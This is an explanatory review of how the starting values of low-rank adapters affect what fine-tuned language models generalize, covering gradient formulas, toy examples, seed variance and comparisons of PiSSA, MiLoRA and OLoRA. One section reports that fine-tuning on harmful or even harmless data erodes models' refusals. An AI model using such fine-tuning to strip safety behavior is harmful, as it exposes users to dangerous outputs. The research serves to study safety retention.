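# How the initialization of low-rank adapters affects what fine-tuned language models generalize

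## How a low-rank adapter is trained and what its starting point changes

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes a large neural network's behavior by training a small addition to it, called an adapter, while leaving the original network unchanged. It is one of the most common ways to fine-tune a language model, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job better. The adapter consists of pairs of matrices, which need initial values before training. The original method fills one matrix in each pair with random numbers and the other with zeros. Researchers have since proposed many other initializations, computed from the model's own weights, gradients, example activations or interpretable features. Most were designed to improve speed or benchmark accuracy.

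An adapter's initialization can also affect behavior that a benchmark does not measure. Many different sets of weights usually fit the same fine-tuning examples but produce different behavior on inputs the examples leave out. The starting point partly determines which set training reaches. For example, a dataset of arithmetic problems leaves out requests for help building a weapon, so the initialization could affect whether the fine-tuned model still refuses them.

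### The adapter and its standard start

A language model stores what it has learned in weight matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A layer with weight matrix W0 takes an input x and produces W0x. Training measures the model's errors with a number called the loss. It then computes the gradient, a table of the same shape as the weights that records how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Finally, it moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, with the learning rate η setting how far. Full fine-tuning does this to every weight in the model.

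That gets expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, worked with GPT-3, where full fine-tuning yields another 175 billion numbers to store for each new task. Their alternative freezes W0 and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

W0x + BAx.

If x has n entries and the output has m, then A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. The number r is the rank. A reads r quantities off the input, B writes r patterns into the output, and the adapter can do nothing in that layer beyond those r directions. The saving is large. An attention matrix in GPT-3 measures 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice even there. After training, an engineer can add BA into W0 once and for all, so the finished model runs no slower than the original.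 (In practice a constant, α/r, multiplies BA. The formulas below leave it out.)

Hu and colleagues initialized A with random Gaussian values and B with zeros, which is still the standard choice. The product BA is then zero, so the model begins fine-tuning with its outputs unchanged. Setting both matrices to zero would also leave the outputs unchanged, but the adapter could not train, because each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor and would therefore be zero.

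Some newer starts make both matrices nonzero, and many of them rely on the singular value decomposition. This is a way of writing any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a number called a singular value, and writes it out along another direction. Pieces with large singular values (the principal components) do most of the matrix's work, and pieces with small ones (the minor components) do little. PiSSA, for example, copies the r strongest pieces of W0 into the adapter. On its own that would count those pieces twice, so the method subtracts the starting product from the frozen matrix:

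W = (W0 − B0A0) + BA.

The part in brackets is the residual weight, which stays frozen. At step zero the two copies of B0A0 cancel, so a nonzero initialization leaves the model's initial outputs unchanged, just as the standard one does. Two initializations can therefore give identical models before training, yet training can move those models in different directions.

### What gets through in the first step

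The difference shows up at once. Suppose training uses plain gradient descent, and write G for the gradient with respect to the whole weight matrix, the one that full fine-tuning would follow. The chain rule gives the gradients for the two thin matrices:

gradient for A = BᵀG

gradient for B = GAᵀ

The raised T means that rows and columns trade places. At the standard start B is zero, so the gradient for A is zero too, and A does not move. B goes from zero to −ηGA0ᵀ. Multiplying the new B by the unmoved A gives the change in the layer's weights:

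ΔW = −η G A0ᵀA0.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this as a lemma in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, a study of adapters trained by reinforcement learning. Full fine-tuning would have changed the weights by −ηG, so the extra factor, A0ᵀA0, comes entirely from the adapter's initialization.

When the rows of A0 have length one and are orthogonal, the factor A0ᵀA0 is a projection. It keeps the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace spanned by those rows and removes the rest. A random start in a wide layer comes close to this case and removes most of the gradient. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on a model whose attention matrices take 1,536 inputs. On average, a random 16-dimensional subspace of that 1,536-dimensional input space captures about 1 percent of a gradient's squared length.

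The formula also gives the effect on inputs that were not in the training batch. Take a single training input x, and let g be the gradient with respect to the layer's output. After one step, the layer's output on some other input x′ has shifted by

−η g (A0x · A0x′),

where the dot stands for the inner product, a measure of overlap. If A0 maps the two inputs to similar places, a lesson on one spills over to the other. If it maps them to perpendicular places, there is no spillover in that layer. When x′ is x itself, this reduces to a theorem in *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning* (2026): a step on B alone moves the output straight down the loss, by an amount proportional to the squared length of A0x. The case of two different inputs bears more directly on safety. Let x be an arithmetic problem and x′ a request for malware,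 and the overlap between A0x and A0x′ sets how much the first lesson disturbs the answer to the second.

Most fine-tuning runs, however, use the optimizer Adam, which rescales every entry of the gradient. The first change to the weights then grows roughly in proportion to the size of A0, rather than with its square, as it does under plain gradient descent. Under both optimizers, A does not move in the first step, and the change to the weights lies in the span of A0's rows.

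### A bias, and how strong a one

From the second step on, B is no longer zero and A begins to receive a gradient. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, write out the general step. For a small learning rate, and in the notation used above, it is approximately

−η (G AᵀA + BBᵀG).

The first term is the gradient filtered through the input directions already in A. The second term filters the gradient by output direction and places no limit on the input side, so it can bring in input directions that A0 left out. When B0 is nonzero, as in PiSSA, the second term is active from the first step. With enough training, A can rotate far from A0, so the starting point biases training but does not constrain it. LoRA-FA, one of the variants that *Normalized Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) compares, does constrain training by freezing the random A, so every change it makes to the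 weights stays within the span of A0's rows.

In practice, A appears to rotate little. Zhang and colleagues show that over a fixed number of small steps, B grows in proportion to η, while A moves from its starting value only in proportion to η². In *LoRA-GA²*, He and Fan (2026) accordingly approximate the accumulated update as the sum of the successive gradients, each multiplied by the same A0ᵀA0. On this account, the starting filter applies well beyond the first step.

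Experiments also show that A stays close to its starting point. In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B separately on classification and on summarization and compared the resulting matrices with a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The A matrices were highly similar when the two runs shared a random seed, even though the tasks differed, but had little in common when the seeds differed, even on the same task. Within a single run, A changed very little between early and late training, and mostly in length rather than direction, while nearly all the change in direction occurred in B.

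In *IPA*, Yin, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a broader set of tasks. They trained Flan-T5 separately on 27 reasoning tasks, from the same initialization each time, until the training loss reached zero. Every A matrix stayed close to its initial values and varied little between tasks. The B matrices differed between tasks in a pattern that closely matched the one produced by full fine-tuning. They conclude that A works mostly as a random projector of features.

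Zhang and colleagues took the rows of A0 from either the strongest or the weakest directions of W0 and set B to zero. A stayed highly similar to the chosen directions throughout training. They also report that updates trained from PiSSA stay concentrated in the directions where PiSSA initialized them. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured the product BA, which starts nonzero under PiSSA and still includes whatever remains of its starting values.

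Some theory seems to point the other way. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, analyzed adapters on a matrix factorization problem in the limit of infinitely small steps. From a standard start with small random values, the adapter first turns toward the direction that the new task needs, and only then does the loss fall. A smaller start makes this alignment phase longer, but it also improves the alignment and lowers the final loss. The extra training time is mild, growing only logarithmically as the start shrinks. Xu and colleagues assume a lot, including that the new task differs from the old one by a single direction which the pretrained weights already contain. Still, their result need not conflict with the experiments. If the usual random start is large compared with the distance that fine-tuning has to travel, training does not need to turn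 A, but from a small enough start it would.

### Two inputs that always agree

A model with three trainable numbers shows both effects. It has two inputs, frozen weights of zero and a rank-1 adapter, in which A is a pair of numbers a = (a1, a2) and B is a single number b. The output is b(a1x1 + a2x2), so the learned weights are (ba1, ba2). Every training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 1. Any pair of learned weights that adds up to 1 fits the data perfectly, such as (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (3, −2).

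Let b start at 0 and a at (s, 0), and let the steps be very small. Both entries of a receive the same gradient because the inputs are equal, so they rise by the same amount c and a ends at (s + c, c). During training, b² and |a|², where |a| is the length of a, grow at the same rate, so b² − |a|² stays at its starting value of −s². At the end, therefore, b² = 2sc + 2c². Fitting the data also requires b(s + 2c) = 1, and for each s only one positive c satisfies both equations.

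| Start | Final a | Final b | Learned weights | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (2, 0) | (2.05, 0.05) | 0.47 | (0.97, 0.03) | 0.95 |
| a = (0.1, 0) | (0.65, 0.55) | 0.84 | (0.54, 0.46) | 0.08 |
| a = (0, 2) | (0.05, 2.05) | 0.47 | (0.03, 0.97) | −0.95 |
| Full fine-tuning from zero | none | none | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 |

Every row has zero training error, so no test on data like the training data could distinguish them. On the new input (1, −1), where the two entries differ for the first time, the outputs range from 0.95 to −0.95.

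The first and third rows differ only in the direction of the start, but their answers have opposite signs. This follows from the first-step formula. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so in full fine-tuning, training on one doesn't change the model's output on the other. If A0 picks out only the first entry, the adapter treats both inputs identically, and everything the model learns about (1, 1) carries over to (1, −1).

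The first and second rows start a in the same direction but at different scales. When a starts large, a small b is enough to reach the target. The gradient for a has b as a factor, so a hardly changes and keeps its starting direction. When a starts small, b has to grow much larger and a grows with it, so the 0.55 that training adds to each entry far outweighs the initial 0.1.

*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós et al., 2024) solves the general version of this model, with any number of inputs. It proves that when many solutions fit the data, training compromises between keeping the weights small and keeping their starting direction. Keeping the starting direction dominates when the input-side weights begin much larger than the output-side weight. The standard LoRA initialization, with a random A and a zero B, therefore favors keeping the starting direction, though how strongly depends on the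 scale of A. The theorem covers a linear model with a single hidden unit, so it doesn't give quantitative predictions for language models.

This ambiguity is fairly common in real data. For example, every request in a set of customer-service dialogues might be harmless and concern the company's product. The model can't tell from these examples whether it should comply because a request is harmless or because it concerns the product. A harmful request about the product corresponds to (1, −1).

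Scale also makes starting points hard to compare. In the example, the steps are so small that the learning rate doesn't affect the endpoint, and the gap between 0.95 and 0.08 comes only from the scale of the start. Real training takes larger steps, which makes the effects of scale and learning rate hard to separate. Under plain gradient descent, doubling A0 changes the first weight update exactly as much as quadrupling the learning rate would. He and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments covering 20 LoRA variants and found performance far more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. So when two starts of different scale are compared at one learning rate, one may do better only because its effective step size suited the task.

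### Refusals after fine-tuning

Three outcomes matter for judging how initialization affects a model's behavior. Out-of-distribution behavior is what the model does on inputs unlike its fine-tuning data. Safety retention is how often it still refuses the harmful requests that the original model refused. Susceptibility to attack is how easily someone can corrupt the model, during training or afterwards, with poisoned data, a hidden trigger or further harmful fine-tuning. Safety retention is a special case of out-of-distribution behavior, since ordinary fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests, but it has its own literature because fine-tuning weakens refusals so easily.

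That literature goes back largely to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The harmfulness score is the average rating. The harmful-answer rate is the share of answers rated 5, a strict threshold that later studies do not always use.

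A deliberate attack, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, raised its harmful-answer rate from 1.8 to 91.8 percent. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the rate. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, at the officially recommended settings. The harmful-answer rate rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent and the harmfulness score from 1.05 to 1.79. The rate rose from 0.6 to 12.1 percent with Dolly, a similar data set, and from 0 to 18.8 percent with a set of instructions about images. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent.

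The damage was also uneven. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and on every harmless data set. Qi and colleagues suspect a bias in the original safety training or in the pretraining text. Whatever the cause, such a consistent pattern suggests that fine-tuning disturbs some parts of a model's safety behavior more than others, as one would expect if the direction of the weight change matters.

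These Llama-2 results come from full fine-tuning, so they do not show whether adapters have the same problem or whether initialization affects it. LoRA confines the change to a few directions, but this does not reliably protect refusals. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites several later studies in which LoRA eroded them too. It defines the goal as lowering the loss on the new task while keeping the model's responses to harmful prompts within a small distance of the original responses. Standard fine-tuning does not limit how far those responses may move, and initialization is one of the few places where a designer can help keep them close without changing the training procedure.

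The learning rate also affects how well refusals survive fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues raised it from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch size, fine-tuning on the same harmless data generally eroded refusals further. An initialization that keeps the weight change small could therefore preserve refusals for the same reason a low learning rate does, regardless of which directions it selects. Researchers have to rule this out before they can attribute the effect to the directions.

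## Random starts and the differences between seeds

Random initialization is the baseline for every other scheme, because computing starting values from a model's weights, gradients or activations takes extra work that is worthwhile only if the result beats random values. The random values can go into A, B or both, and two seeds with the same method can produce models that have similar benchmark scores but behave differently elsewhere.

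### Which matrix gets the random numbers

*The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) showed that, in wide networks, starting with A random and B zero leads to quite different training from starting with B random and A zero, even though the product BA is initially zero in both cases.

The argument is based on estimates of size for a layer with n inputs, where n is in the thousands and the rank is small. Under Adam, each step changes every entry of A and B by about the learning rate, η. Each change is tiny, but the n changes in a row of A align with the training input, so their effects add up and Ax changes by about ηn.

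If A starts random and B starts at zero, the entries of B are about η in size after one step, where η is the learning rate. Once training has moved Ax by ηn, where n is the width, the adapter's output BAx is about η × ηn = η²n. This stays bounded as n grows if η is at most about 1/√n. If B starts random and A starts at zero, the entries of B are about 1 in size from the beginning, so the output is about ηn and η must stay below about 1/n. At a width of 4,096, the limits on η are 1/64 and 1/4,096, each multiplied by a constant that the theory does not determine.

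When B starts random, the highest stable learning rate is about 1/n, where n is the network's width. Steps of that size hardly change a B whose entries have size 1, so in very wide networks B stays at its random values and only A learns. Starting with a random A instead avoids this, but at the highest stable learning rate, Ax grows like √n even though the final output stays bounded. In small test networks, Hayou and colleagues found that the best learning rate for a random A lay between 1/n and 1/√n.

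The same arithmetic qualifies the earlier finding that A hardly moves during training. The entries of a random A have a size of about 1/√n, so with η = 1/n and a width of 4,096, one step changes each entry by less than 2 percent. But Ax starts at about 1 and moves by ηn, which is also about 1. A can therefore look almost unchanged entry by entry and still produce very different outputs for the inputs it trained on. This probably overestimates the change in Ax for real data, because Hayou and colleagues assume a single training example, and gradients from varied examples line up less well.

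On language models, a random A did modestly better than a random B. RoBERTa-large, an older text classifier, reached 90.69 percent on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with a random A and a learning rate of 0.00008. With a random B, its best result was 89.47 percent, at a learning rate of 0.00001. A random A also did better on an easier task, but there both starts had the same best learning rate. These results don't concern behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and Hayou and colleagues point out that their analysis supports no conclusion about generalization because it tracks only the size of the changes, whatever the data.

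### Random numbers in both matrices

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Zero Initialization*, asked whether either matrix needs to start at zero. When B starts at zero, training only brings it to about the size of the learning rate, η. The part of the output change that comes from training A has B as a factor, so it scales with η², and a learning rate ten times too low cuts it a hundredfold. If B starts with random values well above η, the cut is only tenfold. Starting both matrices with random values should therefore make training more tolerant of low learning rates.

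Randomizing both matrices improved T5-Base's accuracy on four language-understanding tasks by up to 10 percent at low learning rates but by about 1 percent near the best rate, so much of the benefit is protection against a badly chosen learning rate. The gains were larger for Llama 3-8B on commonsense and arithmetic reasoning.

When both adapter matrices start with random values, their product is nonzero, so researchers normally subtract it from the pretrained weights to cancel its effect. Li and colleagues compared training with and without this subtraction. At ordinary scales, accuracy after training was the same. Skipping the subtraction lowered accuracy only when the starting values were at least eight times their standard size. They conclude that fine-tuning does not have to start exactly from the pretrained model.

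That conclusion covers only task accuracy, which is all they measured. Training can correct random noise that raises the loss, but damage to a model's refusals doesn't raise the loss on ordinary fine-tuning data. Noise too weak to hurt accuracy may also be too weak to hurt refusals, but the experiment didn't test that. Subtracting the starting product is more cautious, but it complicates serving several adapters from one shared base model, because they all need the same starting product.

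### When only the seed changes

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. Repeating a training run with only the seed changed shows how much the results vary by chance. To show that one initialization is better than another, a study has to find a difference that this variation is unlikely to explain.

This noise can be large at rank 1, where the adapter has only a single direction. In *When Is Rank-1 Enough?*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) trained rank-1 adapters for BLIP-2, an image-and-text model, to write captions. They compared the standard start with their own, Gap-Init, which uses 256 image-caption pairs to compute the average difference between the model's internal states for text and for images in each layer. It then points B in that direction and sets A to zero. In their main result, Gap-Init scored 140.59 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written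 captions, against 98.08 for the standard start.

The gap is much smaller in the repeat runs. Over five seeds, the standard start scored 135.37 ± 7.10 (mean and standard deviation) and Gap-Init scored 140.57 ± 1.44. The standard-start run in the headline comparison scored 98.08. It can't be one of these five, because with that mean and standard deviation none of them could have scored below about 121, so it was either unusually bad or run under different conditions. The two means differ by 5.2 points (95 percent interval roughly −4 to 14), so the five seeds don't establish that Gap-Init is better on average. There is stronger evidence that Gap-Init varies less between seeds, since the standard start's variance is about 24 times as large.

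Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the instability also fits their baselines poorly. They note that a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, so a random B would miss most of the useful gradient. But the standard start sets B to zero, so only the input side of its first step is random. This argument applies to a random B with a zero A, which is not among their baselines.

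Results from Zhao and colleagues hint at how initialization affects out-of-distribution behavior. After training on questions about images, PiSSA, which starts from the strongest components of the weights, scored 63.35 on that task, while Gap-Init scored 57.23. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, Gap-Init scored 92.4 and PiSSA scored 86.9. If this reversal is real, choosing between the two by task accuracy would have meant choosing the one that did worse on hallucination. But the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between seeds, so the reversal could be due to chance.

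Corrupted data can push seeds much further apart. In a 2026 study, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, adapters for Llama-2-7B learned to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative from 10,000 examples, 40 percent of which had the wrong label. One seed reached 95.7 percent accuracy on clean test reviews, another 83.5 percent and a third 27.2 percent. With correct labels, the same three seeds all scored between 94.0 and 94.5 percent. Anyone who ran only the first seed would have concluded that the bad labels did no harm. The study's main results have the same weakness because they come from a single seed. In them, flipping 30 percent of the labels appears to raise Llama-2's accuracy from 94.12 to 95.12 percent.

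A test on ordinary reviews exposed the collapse in that case, but behavior can also shift while the benchmark score stays the same. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with high-rank adapters, using three seeds for each combination of model and instruction data. It measured 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for keeping things as they are. Each score runs from −1 to 1, where positive values match the usual human bias and negative values reverse it.

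| Model and instruction data | Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Status-quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Negativity bias | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| T5, Flan | Endowment effect | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| T5, Flan | In-group bias | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| T5, Flan | MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

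These rows are among the most extreme. For OLMo on Tulu-2, the standard deviation across seeds averages about 0.10 over all 32 biases, and Itzhak and colleagues reasonably call the variability moderate. But a safety evaluation usually concerns one behavior, and the average variability can be moderate even when one bias changes sign between seeds.

### Adapter values, data order and pretraining

None of these results isolates the effect of the adapter's starting values. The seed normally also sets the order of the training examples, and both Itzhak and colleagues and the flipped-label study varied the two together. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), a study of classifiers that label prompts as safe or unsafe, used seeds that set the batch order and the starting values of both the adapter and a new output layer.

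Gap-Init makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of random initialization from other sources of variation, because its adapter contains no random values at rank 1. Its spread of 1.44 points must come from data order and other randomness in training, perhaps including the choice of the 256 pairs. The standard start adds a random A to those sources, and its spread was 7.10 points. This suggests that the random A caused most of the instability, though it might instead make training more sensitive to data order.

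The learning rate also affects how much results vary between seeds. When Alderete and colleagues trained adapters at a conventional rate of 0.0002, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.99 points across 15 seeds. At a rate of 0.00005, which they chose on separate validation data, the standard deviation fell to 0.65 points. Zhao and colleagues used 0.0002 for every initialization, so a lower rate might have reduced the variation in their random baseline without any new initialization.

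A cleaner design would train on every combination of several sets of starting values and several data orders. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, did this for pretraining, with small transformers that learn the geometry of a map from statements about cities. They pretrained 100 models, one for each combination of ten initializations and ten data orders, and fine-tuned each on a new task. A seed's original performance barely predicted how well its initialization did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initializations (0.02). Good results came from particular combinations. The result concerns whole models trained from scratch, but if adapters behave the same way, there may be no reliably good starting values to find and reuse.

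The pretraining seed also strongly affects what a model generalizes after fine-tuning. Yang and Park pretrained 278 of their small models with different seeds and then fine-tuned them identically. The models' accuracy on city combinations missing from the fine-tuning data ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although their final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of these models with 14 different data orders each. The pretraining seed accounted for 90 percent of the variance in that experiment and 74 percent in a second one with 43 randomly chosen models.

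Yang and Park found a similar range in real language models. They used the 160-million and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of public models. Each version has ten copies that differ only in pretraining seed. They fine-tuned every copy on the home cities of 400 invented people and the country of each city. For 240 of the people, the training data also included questions about which country they live in. They then tested each copy on the same question for the other 160 people, which requires combining the two facts. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones, compared with 0.05 for guessing. Each copy was fine-tuned only once in this comparison, so the ranges include some fine-tuning noise.

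Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data between their two models and reached a compatible conclusion. Patterns of bias grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data, although the groups overlapped heavily in both cases.

Comparisons of adapter starts normally use the same pretrained model for every start, so the pretraining seed adds no noise to the difference between them. But the result may not hold for a model pretrained with a different seed. For example, a start that preserves refusals in one pretrained model may not do so in another. Adapter seeds and data order do add noise to the comparison, which can be reduced by averaging over more runs.

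The amount of noise also depends on the case. In Yang and Park's experiment, the best models stayed good and the worst stayed bad under all 14 data orders, while one borderline model ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. Llama-2 with 40 percent wrong labels may also have been borderline. A model that has almost stopped refusing after fine-tuning could be another such case, and a single run would be least informative there.

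### How many seeds a claim needs

The number of runs follows from the size of the difference and the spread between seeds. Let σ be the standard deviation across seeds, equal for both starts, and Δ the true difference between their averages. Rearranging the formula that Alderete and colleagues use for the smallest detectable difference gives the number of seeds per start:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

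The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. When the difference is as large as the spread between seeds, each start needs 16 seeds. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds needed.

| Outcome | Spread σ | Difference Δ | Seeds per start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-safety accuracy, conventional learning rate | 1.99 points | 2 points | 16 |
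| Prompt-safety accuracy, tuned learning rate | 0.65 points | 2 points | 2 |
| Average cognitive bias, OLMo on Tulu-2 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Status-quo bias, OLMo on Tulu-2 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 76 |

The smallest seed counts are too low because the formula treats σ as known, and three runs give a poor estimate of it. Assuming a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. For Gap-Init, where the two spreads differ, a version of the formula with separate variances gives 16 seeds per start to detect the observed 5.2-point gap, but Zhao and colleagues ran five.

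Occasional collapses need a different calculation, since they may barely change the average. Suppose fine-tuning removes a model's refusals for one seed in ten. Three runs would all miss the problem 73 percent of the time (0.9³), and it would take 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Even after five runs without a collapse, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the collapse rate is 45 percent.

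## Starts taken from the strongest or weakest components of the pretrained weights

An adapter's starting values can also be computed from the pretrained weights. This requires no training examples and little time; Zhang and colleagues needed 3.5 minutes on one GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model. Three methods introduced the main versions in 2024. PiSSA trains the strongest components of each weight matrix, MiLoRA trains the weakest, and OLoRA starts from perpendicular directions of length one.

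### Three starts for one small matrix

The singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as

W0 = σ1u1v1ᵀ + σ2u2v2ᵀ + σ3u3v3ᵀ + …

Here v is an input direction, u an output direction and σ a singular value, with the largest first. Let Ur and Vr hold the first r output and input directions as columns, and let Σr be the diagonal matrix of the first r singular values. Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *PiSSA*, start the adapter at

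B0 = Ur√Σr and A0 = √ΣrVrᵀ.

The square roots split each singular value evenly between the two matrices, so B0A0 reproduces the r strongest components exactly. *MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula with the r smallest singular values and their directions. Both methods freeze the rest of W0 as the residual weight.

The name OLoRA refers to two different starts. *OLoRA* (Büyükakyüz, 2024) uses the QR decomposition, which turns the columns of W0, one after another, into perpendicular unit vectors. Q contains these vectors, and R contains the coefficients for rebuilding W0 from them. B0 is the first r columns of Q, and A0 is the first r rows of R. Zhang and colleagues use the same name for a simpler start, B0 = Ur and A0 = Vrᵀ, which keeps PiSSA's directions and drops the singular values.

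A 2-by-2 matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) shows how much these choices differ. Its singular values are 9 and 1. For both inputs and outputs, the strong direction is (0.71, 0.71) and the weak direction is (0.71, −0.71). The last column of the table gives the size of the first weight change under plain gradient descent when the gradient has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. With full fine-tuning, that size would be 1.

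| Rank-1 start | B0 | A0 | Rows of B0A0 | First change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | (2.12, 2.12) | (2.12, 2.12) | (4.5, 4.5), (4.5, 4.5) | 11.0 |
| MiLoRA | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) | 1.2 |
| OLoRA, singular vectors | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | 1.2 |
| OLoRA, QR | (0.78, 0.62) | (6.40, 6.25) | (5, 4.88), (4, 3.90) | 57.7 |

PiSSA and the singular-vector version of OLoRA train the same direction, but PiSSA's first change is nine times as large. The first change in the QR version of OLoRA is even larger, because A0 contains all of the matrix's scale and the change depends on the square of A0. Findings about one version of OLoRA therefore don't apply to the other.

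The QR version also depends on the order of the inputs. Swapping the two columns of the example changes B0 to (0.62, 0.78) but leaves the singular values and output directions the same. The columns of Q are generally not left singular vectors, although Büyükakyüz describes them that way. *QR-LoRA* (2025) partly corrects this with column pivoting, which reorders the columns so that earlier directions account for more of the matrix.

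### Essential directions or spare room

Meng and colleagues designed PiSSA to fix slow training. They argue that when an adapter starts with one random matrix and one zero matrix, the first gradients are small or point in random directions, which wastes training steps. Training the strongest components directly should fit new data faster, because they contribute most to the matrix's output. But changing these components could also damage the model's existing abilities, which may depend on them.

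Wang and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar view of the weights. They argue that the strong components hold knowledge that many tasks need, while the weak ones hold noise or rarely needed information, so training only the weak ones should preserve the model's existing abilities. *KaSA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also treats the weak components as noise, but deletes them before training.

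A singular value measures how strongly a layer amplifies a direction, not how often real inputs contain that direction or which behaviors rely on it. In *SoMA*, Yun, Chae and colleagues (2024) removed groups of components from DINOv2, a vision model, and checked which objects it then failed to recognize. Without the weakest components, it failed on classes that depend on texture or fine detail, such as particular dog breeds. A language model's refusals could depend on strong or weak components, and we can't tell which from the singular values alone.

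### Each start wins under its own settings

The 2024 papers report conflicting accuracy results. Meng and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models on 100,000 math examples, and PiSSA beat standard LoRA on all three. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, LLaMA 2-7B scored 42.3 percent with LoRA and 53.1 with PiSSA. Wang and colleagues found PiSSA worse than standard LoRA on math and commonsense reasoning, and MiLoRA better than both. On commonsense questions, LLaMA 2-7B averaged 73.8 percent with PiSSA, 77.6 with LoRA and 79.2 with MiLoRA.

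Wang and colleagues traced the conflict to the training settings. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 100,000 math examples at rank 128, once with PiSSA's published settings and once with their own. The table gives average accuracy on two math benchmarks.

| Settings | Standard LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the PiSSA paper | 23.6 | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| From the MiLoRA paper | 33.7 | 30.8 | 35.1 |

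PiSSA's settings combine a low learning rate, 0.00002, with a large batch. Switching to other settings added 10.1 points for LoRA and 12.5 for MiLoRA, but only 1.4 for PiSSA. PiSSA's larger starting values may already make each step bigger, which would explain the difference. If so, the learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each start.

In a further experiment, GSM8K accuracy was 60.7 percent when the adapter started from the strongest components, 63.2 percent from a random selection and 64.0 percent from the weakest. Under these settings, the strongest components did worse than a random selection, but the weakest did little better than one. The 0.8-point gap between the weakest and random selections is smaller than the standard error of a single score on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, about 1.3 points.

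Büyükakyüz compared the QR start, called OLoRA, with standard LoRA on five models, two ranks and six question-answering tasks. OLoRA scored higher in 53 of the 60 comparisons. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.0003, although Büyükakyüz had noticed that OLoRA generally did better at higher rates than LoRA. The study didn't measure forgetting.

### How much the model forgets

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on math with each method, then compared each resulting model's next-word predictions on Wikipedia text with those of the original model. The forgetting loss, where lower means closer to the original, was 2.54 for MiLoRA, 3.24 for standard LoRA and 6.07 for PiSSA. Each figure includes the original model's own uncertainty about the next word, so the ratios between them mean little, but the differences show that PiSSA changed the predictions most.

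A larger weight change doesn't explain PiSSA's results well. For one attention matrix in the middle of the model, Wang and colleagues measured the combined size of the r strongest components of the weight change, which was 68.2 for LoRA, 55.8 for PiSSA and 45.0 for MiLoRA. (PiSSA's full change may be somewhat larger, since its rank can reach 2r.) PiSSA's change differed in direction, overlapping with the pretrained matrix at 17.6 on their measure, compared with 1.8 for LoRA and 1.5 for a random matrix. This supports the worry that training the strong components disturbs old abilities.

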